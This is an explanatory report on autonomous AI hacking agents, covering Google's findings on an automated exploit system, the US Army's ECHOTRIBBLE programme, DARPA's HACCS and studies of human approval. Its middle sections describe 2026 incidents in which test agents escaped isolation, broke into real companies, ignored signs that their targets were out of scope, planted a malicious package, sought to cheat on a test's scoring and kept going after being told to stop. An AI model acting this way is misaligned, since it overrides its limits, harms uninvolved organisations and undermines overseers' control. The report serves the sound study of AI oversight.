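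Across all its cases, Anthropic concludes that human operators kept the decisions that mattered most to them, especially choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. GTG-1002 comes close to this pattern. Victims might care more about other things, such as an unstable exploit or a forgotten back door. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The cases are Anthropic's most notable ones rather than a representative sample.

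### Google's report of attacks with nobody in the loop

On 16 November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described a system that ran without even these approvals. Its researchers had found an exposed server holding data stolen from victims and a program they named exploit_agent. The program uses several AI agents to compare widely used software before and after a vendor's fix, identify the flaw it repairs, write an exploit and use it against computers not yet updated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

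Google did not attribute the attacks to a state or a named group. Its evidence about the hackers consists of Russian-language comments in the code, which do not identify a government. The stolen data came from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

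The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes a narrower claim from the report, that the hackers fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing back doors, and the quoted claim does not cover who or what ran them. Google also has something to sell, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings alongside its own AI defence product. Still, the server and the stolen data are physical traces of a kind that Anthropic never published for GTG-1002.

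People still wrote the program, supplied the keys for the AI models and filled in a configuration file with a section for "auto-exploitation". The French victims suggest that somebody also chose a type of target, but nobody decided whether to attack each particular victim. A website became a target because it matched a description and lacked an update, much as a server in the air-defence example became one by relaying radar data.

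The system can run without human review partly because its mistakes do its owner little harm. After vendors fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. When an exploit fails against one website, the program can try the next, so no operator needs to read a report first. If the failed attempt crashes the server, it harms the website's owner.

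According to Otto, attacks like these also leave obvious traces because the tools sacrifice stealth for speed. That is more acceptable to a criminal who wants quick access to many websites than to a spy who hopes to read a ministry's mail for years. The spy has much more to lose from one clumsy attempt, so it is in the spy's own interest to require human approval before exploitation. This incentive weakens as agents become stealthier. Google's report also mentions a China-linked group that was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

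## ECHOTRIBBLE and the US Army's plans for AI hacking agents

The hackers Google described could leave their program unsupervised because its mistakes did them little harm. An army has more to lose, but in 2026 US Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and hacks military targets, asked companies for a hacking tool that needs hardly any supervision. Some details of the programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, are public because the command was looking for bidders. Others come from documents that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained and wrote about in October.

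### What the Army asked for

The command's technology centre runs the programme with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), and they presented it to companies in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes CFIC's public pages, which describe a tool that moves through infrastructure by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which are not connected to outside networks. In one example from the public slides, the software starts on a laptop, searches the local network for other devices, and creates new versions of itself for an iPad, a desktop Mac and a Windows 11 machine.

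*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a leaked question-and-answer document for bidders that describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. This makes the purpose clearer than the passages above, which could almost describe a tool for cleaning up the Army's own computers. Neutralizing could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

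Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, describes agents that would spread much like a computer worm, report to the Army as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send, and destroy themselves when finished. The Army could program them with "predefined triggers" that dictate what and where to attack, but they must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage.

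Companies sent in 65 white papers, and five companies presented their ideas between 6 and 8 October. The assessment team chose one bid on 8 October. CFIC did not name the winner but said a statement of work and a contract would follow. The June slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, six months after the start of work. That schedule looks out of date, since the winner would have had less than seven weeks to meet it. Six months from the selection would be April 2027. It is unclear whether the company has delivered anything yet.

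### Who would make the five decisions

Suppose the Army wants to disable a server that an enemy unit uses to control its drones. The server is on a disconnected network at the unit's headquarters. The agent starts on an officer's laptop. The officer also uses the laptop at home, where the family has an iPad and a desktop computer.

People would choose the target, at least in outline, when they wrote the triggers. Nothing reported so far shows how specific a trigger has to be. If it contains the drone server's serial number, a person has picked the machine, but if it describes any computer that runs drone-control software, the agent picks the machine, as it did with the air-defence relays. The documents also use "target" in more than one sense. On the slides, the software on the laptop "identifies other potential targets", meaning the devices it will copy itself to. The family's iPad would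 be a target in that sense, even though it isn't what the operation is meant to attack.

The agent would probably choose which exploit to use. If it has to move from an iPad to a Windows PC, it needs a different way into each, and it may be unable to consult an operator. The Army could still limit it to exploits that officials had already reviewed. An agent that was free to find new flaws might use a zero-day before any official knew the flaw existed.

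Movement is the agent's job by design, since it must navigate by itself.

The choice of effect is the least clear of the five decisions. Disabling the drone server for an hour, wiping it, and removing one program from it would all fit the bidders' document. A lawyer could consider wiping the server an attack under the law of war, but not disabling it for an hour. American approval rules also depend on how serious the effect is, so whoever authorises the mission has to know which effect to expect. The reported passages don't show whether the triggers would fix the effect or leave the agent to choose it.

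The agent would self-destruct once its task was complete. But the copy on the family's iPad will never complete the task, because the drone server isn't there, so it needs another condition for stopping, such as a date. The triggers that The Intercept describes cover what and where to attack, but not when the agent should stop if it can't find its target. The winning company may well add such a condition.

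### Why nobody could supervise it live

A person in the loop needs two-way contact with the agent, and a person on the loop needs a steady flow of information from it and a way to order it to stop. Neither is possible on the headquarters network, so once the agent has crossed onto that network, perhaps on a memory stick, it operates without a person in or on the loop, whatever the Army's policy is.

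The need for stealth limits how often the agent on the officer's laptop can ask for instructions. It has an internet connection, but the enemy could notice any message it sends. Suppose, for illustration, that each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the agent. That is the total risk if the agent asks for approval only once. If it asks before each of 200 steps, the chance that at least one message exposes it is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

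The need for stealth is therefore a good reason not to make a human approve every step, but it does little to justify skipping approval of the effect. On a connected network, an agent could reach its target, send one short message asking for approval, and wait for a reply. "Minimal" oversight is compatible with this, and the Army could require it wherever a connection exists.

Copying makes supervision even harder. If every copy makes three more, the fifth generation has 243 members, and an order to stop the operation has to reach all of them, though some may be on machines that are switched off or disconnected.

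The plan for self-destruction would also make later investigation harder. If a copy crashed a clinic's computer on its way and then deleted itself, the Army might never find out. For its defensive agents, by contrast, the Army has asked for a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, DefenseScoop reports. An offensive agent could send home an encrypted log before deleting itself, but that would require another transmission, which it couldn't make from the headquarters network.

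### The Army's statement that a human is in the loop

Four days after the selection, the head of Army Cyber Command gave a very different account of how it uses AI. "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank told a conference in Washington, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board inside the command then decides for each task whether an agent may do it unsupervised.

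The agents come from Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people that the command set up in April. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, reports that the group trains every agent for a "work role", a job the command would otherwise give to a soldier. The roles include network analyst and exploitation analyst, who works out how to get into and use other people's systems. The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the Army's own network. People check the agents' work and retrain them.

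In October, Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed yet and that the command wanted to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). In August, he had described a daily discussion of which risks a person should answer for and which an agent could, though at that point people answered for all of them (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*).

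The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because Eubank was describing the agents his command was using in October, when ECHOTRIBBLE did not yet have a contract. The board might later decide whether to release ECHOTRIBBLE too, though nobody has said so publicly.

But the board's method suits an agent on the Army's own network much better. There, staff can watch the agent for weeks and withdraw a permission if the agent goes wrong. They could test ECHOTRIBBLE on a mock-up of the enemy headquarters, but they could not watch it in the real one. Its first mission on a disconnected network would also be its first without supervision, so the Army could not gradually loosen its guardrails there. For Eubank's statement to remain true, the Army must either keep ECHOTRIBBLE off such networks or not use it at all.

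"Human-in-the-loop" also seems to mean something looser here than approval before every act. According to Ceder, the AI teams check in with the human team daily. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, each daily check would cover about three months of an officer's work, which would make it closer to an audit than to prior approval. The command may require separate approval for risky steps between checks, and Eubank's remarks about risk suggest that it does.

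The board also approves kinds of task rather than individual operations. It might reasonably conclude that an agent can delete malware from the Army's computers without asking. The officials who authorise effects decide whether the agent may delete something from a foreign computer in a given operation.

### DARPA's programme against botnets

The Pentagon had considered agents like these before. In 2017 its research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) to counter botnets, which are networks of devices hijacked, usually without their owners' knowledge. One botnet, Mirai, had knocked out internet services on the US East Coast the previous October. According to Defense One's *DARPA looks for tech to wipe out botnets, cyberattacks* (2017), DARPA wanted software that would stop botnets without the device owners' permission, because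 existing methods were too slow.

*Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (Keromytis, 2017), the programme manager's briefing for bidders, sets out the steps. One set of tools would find infected networks and identify the devices on them. Another would generate exploits for known flaws and use them to insert an agent. The agent would then move from device to device until it found the botnet's software, which it would neutralize.

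DARPA's project closely resembles ECHOTRIBBLE, but DARPA made the limits on the agents part of the research. Keromytis asked bidders to "encode and reason about bounding boxes and terminating conditions", meaning where an agent may go and when it must stop. These limits were part of the agent's "rules of operation".

| | HACCS, 2017 | ECHOTRIBBLE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent neutralizes | Botnet software on devices that mostly belong to bystanders | "Threats/targets", mainly in offensive missions |
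| Exploits | Known flaws only | No limit reported |
| Stealth | Not a primary concern | A central requirement |
| Side effects | Minimise them, and measure any that remain | No requirement reported |
| Critical infrastructure | The rules cover whether and how to act there | No rule reported |
| When it ends | Terminating conditions; a limited time for any agent that stays behind | Self-destruction after the task |
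| Proof that it obeys its rules | Formal verification | None reported |

The right-hand column may gain entries as the Army publishes more or the contractor writes its own safeguards. But DARPA told bidders about these limits at the start, when the limits could influence the design.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets a written specification, for example that it never restarts a device. DARPA wanted bidders to have verified 95 per cent of the agent's code, as well as the rules themselves, by the last phase of HACCS. That would be much harder for an agent built on a large language model, because nobody wrote the code that determines its choices. Developers could instead verify a small program that checks each command before the agent can run it.

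Even a perfect proof that an agent will obey its rules doesn't prevent mistakes if the agent starts from bad information. DARPA's final goal was to detect botnets and identify networks with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose that a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about infected and clean networks alike, and that it examines a million networks, of which 1 in 100 is infected (an invented rate). It would correctly flag 9,500 of the 10,000 infected networks and wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 clean ones. Agents that entered every flagged network would find no botnet in most of them and leave, but they would have broken into nearly 50,000 clean networks while obeying their rules.

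In his slides, Keromytis calls operations against individual botnet devices feasible but "unreliable and unsafe", and lists Welchia, a 2003 worm that spread to remove another worm and clogged networks in the process. When someone at the briefing asked whether such a defence required authority for offensive operations, Keromytis replied that doctrine, authorities and law were outside the programme's technical scope, and that the technology would go to partners with the legal authority to use it. DARPA had bidders define how an agent would follow its limits, but a later user would still have to decide what an agent could lawfully do to a bystander's router.

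### Limits instead of live approval

If nobody can supervise an agent on the headquarters network, any decision that a person wants to make has to be written into its instructions before launch. Some limits work well when set in advance. The makers could encrypt the destructive part of the software with a key that the agent can compute only from the drone server's hardware details. That part would stay locked on any other machine, however the agent interpreted its orders. They could also cap the number of copies and have each copy delete itself after ten days. Ordinary code would enforce these limits, so they would count among the safeguards that Davidovic recommends.

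The authorising official can approve limits like these knowing fairly precisely what they permit, which makes them better than an operator's two-minute approval based on an agent's summary. Writing the limits also forces somebody to ask about the family's iPad while there is still time to exclude it.

They work much less well for facts that change. Suppose the two countries agree to a ceasefire on the fourth day. An agent on a connected machine could receive an order to stop, but the one inside the headquarters cannot, so it disables the server on the sixth day. A shorter lifetime would reduce this risk, but more missions would expire before they succeed. The unit might also have lent the server to a rescue service. The agent could have instructions to look for signs of civilian use, but someone would have to think of them in advance, and the agent would have to apply them correctly without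 consulting anyone.

An agent's judgement may also be weakest on a disconnected network, where it can't call on a powerful model in a data centre the way GTG-1002 did. It has to bring a smaller model that runs on the enemy's hardware, or work without one.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, described a different problem to The Intercept: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an American water utility whose computers the enemy has hijacked to direct its own hacking. An agent that pursued the enemy through those computers might shut down the utility as well. He also worries about small businesses and law firms that have nobody to look after their security.

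This is the most useful of the objections, because it exposes a gap in the triggers as The Intercept describes them. Encrypting the payload would keep it from going off at the utility, but the agent could still crash something while breaking in. The agent's route therefore needs its own limit, such as a list of networks it may enter. Such a list is hard to write because the enemy often hides on other people's machines, and a strict one would sometimes leave the agent stuck. On a connected network it could then ask an operator, but on a disconnected one it should stop, since whoever approved the mission never considered the owner of the next machine.

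William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, argues that today's public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that helps a soldier recognize when an action is a bad idea. Current models know a great deal about hospitals and water plants, so a lack of general knowledge is probably not the main difficulty. Marcellino makes a stronger argument that an agent with a goal and badly built software around it may pursue that goal in ways its operators never intended. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, goes further and calls autonomous systems with a mandate to neutralize threats "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, but the agents that entered unintended systems in 2026 are evidence for his concern.

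### The case for speed

The Army's public argument for autonomy is mostly about defence. In the spring it invited 14 technology companies to work through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the participants examined how AI agents could help fend off continuous attacks. In the scenario an official described to AFCEA, an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. No team of people could approve each response in time. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* predicted the same problem for battlefield devices before today's agents existed.

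The exercise led to Project Griffin, in which agents will detect attacks on the Army's networks and respond to them, at least some of the time together with a human operator. So the Army still plans to involve humans even when a response has to be fast.

An attacker seldom needs to act so quickly, because it chooses when to begin and can prepare for months, as the operators of Glowing Symphony did. Speed matters once the defenders notice the intrusion and start locking the agent out, or if the target is about to move. Even in those cases, the Army could normally approve the effect beforehand.

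A better argument for ECHOTRIBBLE is that it could reach places where no operator can follow. If the drone server is on a disconnected network, the Army can't choose a supervised hacking operation. It can send an agent with fixed limits, leave the drones flying, or bomb the headquarters, which might kill people in the building and next door. An agent allowed to disable only one server could easily be the least harmful of the three. But this argument applies only once the agent loses its connection, so it gives the Army no reason to do without a supervisor while the agent is still on the officer's laptop.

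Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army's own Cyber Institute are more cautious about the pace. They describe a "control deficit" in which agents are spreading through cyber operations faster than technical safeguards, rules for their use and operators' grounds for trusting them are developing. An Army official warned bidders for the defensive agents that an adversary can attack the agents themselves if they are vulnerable. ECHOTRIBBLE would take that risk onto enemy networks, where any copy that failed to delete itself would give the defenders a working American hacking tool to study and perhaps reuse.

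## The 2026 test intrusions and whether agents know when to stop

An agent that works alone on an enemy network, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, has to detect when it has reached the wrong machine. Tests of commercial models in 2026 gave some evidence of how well agents do this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated.

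Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, was open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. No prompt listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody monitored the logs in real time.

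### Four wrong targets

In the earliest incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop. It had accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and issued the command to abort, which failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information. At three points it wrote in its reasoning that a machine might have nothing to do with the exercise, but it carried on. The run ended when the model had used up its computing budget.

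Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the run, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It described the website and its 433 users as real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. It downloaded user records, changed some and deleted an account. The model attacked this company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all of them that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it stopped attacking only when the company's server stopped responding.

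Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which tried to reach a fictional company by publishing a malicious software package for the company's staff to install. It published the package on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it had noticed signs that it was on the real internet and written that attacking that way there would be "NOT okay". But it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine security certificates and the systems' clocks showed 2026. When outside computers began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Fifteen installed it, and one leaked passwords that the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed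 out.

The only model that stopped because its victim was real was an internal research model. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's assigned target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's systems, where it installed a remote-control script. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

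### Evidence the models had and did not act on

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised its mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified its evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could recognise real systems, but rarely did so once its plan depended on their being fake.

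Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic restarted the run many times from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With the added evidence, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of reruns.

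Opus 4.7 responded more to being forbidden access than to evidence that its target was real. In reruns it acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that activity was reading rather than changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

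A state's hacking agent would know that its targets were real, so it should be less prone to Mythos 5's mistake, but it could easily repeat Opus 4.7's. An agent sent after a ministry's servers might find a machine with a similar name connected to them and infer from the connection that it belonged to the ministry. The agent would also have to ignore notices that forbid access, since many legitimate targets display them. It would therefore depend mainly on the operator's instructions to tell what is out of bounds.

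The timing of those instructions matters too. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. It stopped in 55 per cent when it took one turn between the reminder and the step, and in 40 per cent when it took three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. These reruns began in the middle of an attack, so the model might follow a scope set at the start more reliably. Still, the result is a good reason to have software repeat the limits before each consequential step rather than rely on an order the agent read days earlier.

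The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after testing. Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it had recognised the real company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It stopped in 5.5 per cent of these reruns. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions are closely linked, a model that has once chosen to continue might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

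### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused a much larger incident in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test that included tasks nobody could solve. They escaped their isolated environment and looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

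Unlike most of the Claude models, these agents did not mistake their victim for part of the exercise. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and many wrote that it was out of scope. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An agent can therefore recognise that a target is wrong and still attack it to get something it can use.

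People at OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert on 27 June led its responders to the hacking test, and that on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July they took a compromised service offline, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The on-call staff were the humans on the loop. They had the alert and the power to intervene, but apparently didn't understand how serious the agents' behaviour was.

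The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. At least one agent mistook the lockout for a temporary fault and decided to wait until the service recovered.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

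### What it takes to end an operation

Ending an operation takes more than stopping the next command. Someone has to notice that the operation rests on a false premise, give up the goal, halt every copy of the agent, undo its changes and tell the victim.

| Step | Claude incidents | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the false premise | The research model did, after breaking in; Opus 4.7 saw that the company was real but assumed it had permission | Many agents knew that the attack was out of scope |
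| Give up the goal | Opus 4.6 tried eight times; the research model abandoned its attack | One agent is known to have refused |
| Halt every copy | Staff stopped all hacking tests on 23 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI's staff began shutting down the tests on 20 July |
| Undo the changes | PyPI's software removed the package; people handled the other repairs | Staff at both companies |
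| Tell the victim | Anthropic's staff | OpenAI's staff, after Hugging Face had found the breach |

An agent can give up more easily if it has a way to end the task. Anthropic reran the research model's exercise and told the model it could stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic started the reruns from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. So an exit seems to work best before the agent has begun looking for a substitute target. A government could easily provide one, but it should check that the command works, because Opus 4.6 had an exit command that failed.

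OpenAI took more than a week to halt every copy, even on computers it controlled. It started containing the incident on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The Army would have a harder time halting copies of ECHOTRIBBLE on an enemy's machines.

Anything an agent leaves behind can also enable another intrusion. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the compromised systems. The Dutch draft law's duty to remove hacking tools would cover some of this work, but no cleanup can take back records that an agent has already copied.

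None of OpenAI's agents tried to alert a person, and an automated search of their transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Anthropic tried to notify the first three victims of its models on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. A spy agency would have strong reasons to keep quiet after entering the wrong company's network, and the agent can't weigh a diplomatic embarrassment against the company's need to change its passwords. An official would have to decide whether to tell the company, and the agent would first have to report the mistake.

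The intrusions were discovered late mainly because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and within a day found three incidents, the earliest from April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that this search missed a batch of transcripts, so the January break-in came to light only in August, about seven months after it happened. OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents. In a war, the duty to suspend an unlawful attack would help the victims little if it took that long to notice the error.

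### Whether better configuration and training will fix it

In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement, and was somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models had stopped. By September it had come to think that the models had acted recklessly and read the evidence in ways that suited their task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents and that current training methods can probably correct these particular faults.

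One of those methods is to give a model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on early exercises of this kind but released one trained without them, which its employees found much more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

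OpenAI reached a similar diagnosis. It had sometimes rewarded agents during training for exploiting their surroundings, and had trained the main model to be highly persistent. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI plans stricter isolation, closer monitoring, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test.

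These improvements are real, but a rate of about one in three is still far too high for an unsupervised agent. The true rate could be lower, because the software running Anthropic's exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they also wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The exercises therefore can't show what the models would do to a real company that they mistook for a fake one. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at the point where the research model had stopped, it backed off in about 14 per cent of reruns, more often than any other model tested.

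Better configuration can help only if the agent is supposed to stay inside a closed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. A state would do the same with any agent it sent into foreign networks, so the state would depend much more on the agent's judgement and on limits that the agent can't change.

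Armies and spy agencies also want persistent agents, because one that gives up at the first obstacle is useless to them. But an agent that never gives up may end up in the database of a company that was not its target. Training could teach agents to tell obstacles they should work around from limits they should respect, but developers have only recently begun to measure how well their models do this. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

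All of this evidence comes from companies' tests, and it isn't a failure rate for state operations. The models lacked their usual safeguards, and the Claude prompts set no clear scope, though a competent agency would presumably set one. The published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but the company hasn't published how often a model came across a real system and left it alone. Before using an agent, an agency could measure how often it stops on practice missions where the target is missing and there are uninvolved systems that resemble it.

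## Studies of whether human approval catches mistakes

If an agent doesn't reliably stop by itself, the agency using it can have a person approve the agent's actions. Early results on how often people notice bad requests are discouraging. In three experiments published in 2026, reviewers approved between 24 and 86 per cent of the requests they should have refused, depending on the task and what they could see. None of the experiments tested trained military operators.

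### From a single command to the whole goal

The phrase "human in the loop" suits a missile launch, which a person either approves or doesn't. Drinkall (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025) notes that the debate on autonomy has focused mostly on weapons that choose when to strike after launch, even as armed forces have been bringing language models into their command systems.

An agent is harder to fit into this scheme. It makes thousands of choices in the foreign or defence ministry's network, and the significance of each can depend on earlier ones. For example, downloading a file is routine unless the agent has just filled it with hospital records. A person could approve each action (a single command), each step (a group of commands with one purpose), each phase of the operation, or only the goal.

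Approving every action fails on arithmetic alone. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 7,200 an hour. If a person reviews each one for ten seconds, an hour of the agent's work needs 72,000 seconds of review, or 20 hours. Twenty operators working without a break could keep up, but none of them would see the whole operation. Suppose that a step takes the agent ten minutes and a phase takes two hours. In an eight-hour run, the options are:

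| What the person approves | Example | Actions per approval | Approvals in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Run one command on the mail server | 1 | 57,600 |
| Each step | Get into the archive with the administrator's password | 1,200 | 48 |
| Each phase | Move through the network | 14,400 | 4 |
| The goal | Collect the correspondence about the border | 57,600 | 1 |

A government could truthfully describe every row as "human in the loop". GTG-1002's operators, who spent minutes reviewing hours of work, were near the third row, and the US Army's governance board approves whole kinds of task. A law that requires a human in the loop therefore has to specify what the human approves. Approving larger units of work leaves more time for each decision but makes the reviewer rely more on summaries.

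### What a person on the loop needs

A person who supervises an agent without approving its actions needs to see what is happening, have time to react and have a working way to stop the agent.

An operator can hardly follow a log that grows by 7,200 lines an hour, and needs to see the few events that matter, such as a new machine, a new account or a server whose owner nobody has identified. Dotterrer and colleagues, writing about defensive agents, add that operators must be able to understand why an agent acted and judge whether to intervene. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert before the Hugging Face intrusion but apparently lacked that understanding.

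How quickly an operator must catch a mistake depends on what the agent is doing. If an operator needs 30 seconds to notice and understand a mistake, the agent takes another 60 actions in the meantime. That may be tolerable while it is listing folders, but not while it is deleting mailboxes. Software could hold every deletion for two minutes so that the operator can cancel it, but this would slow the agent, and the deletion would still go through if the operator was distracted.

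Operators must be able to stop an agent even if it ignores their instructions, so they need a control outside the agent, such as a switch that cuts its network access. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

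### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

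*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

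People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after getting AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice, with those who got no practice questions right doing so more than 25 per cent of the time and those who got every one right doing so 18 per cent of the time.

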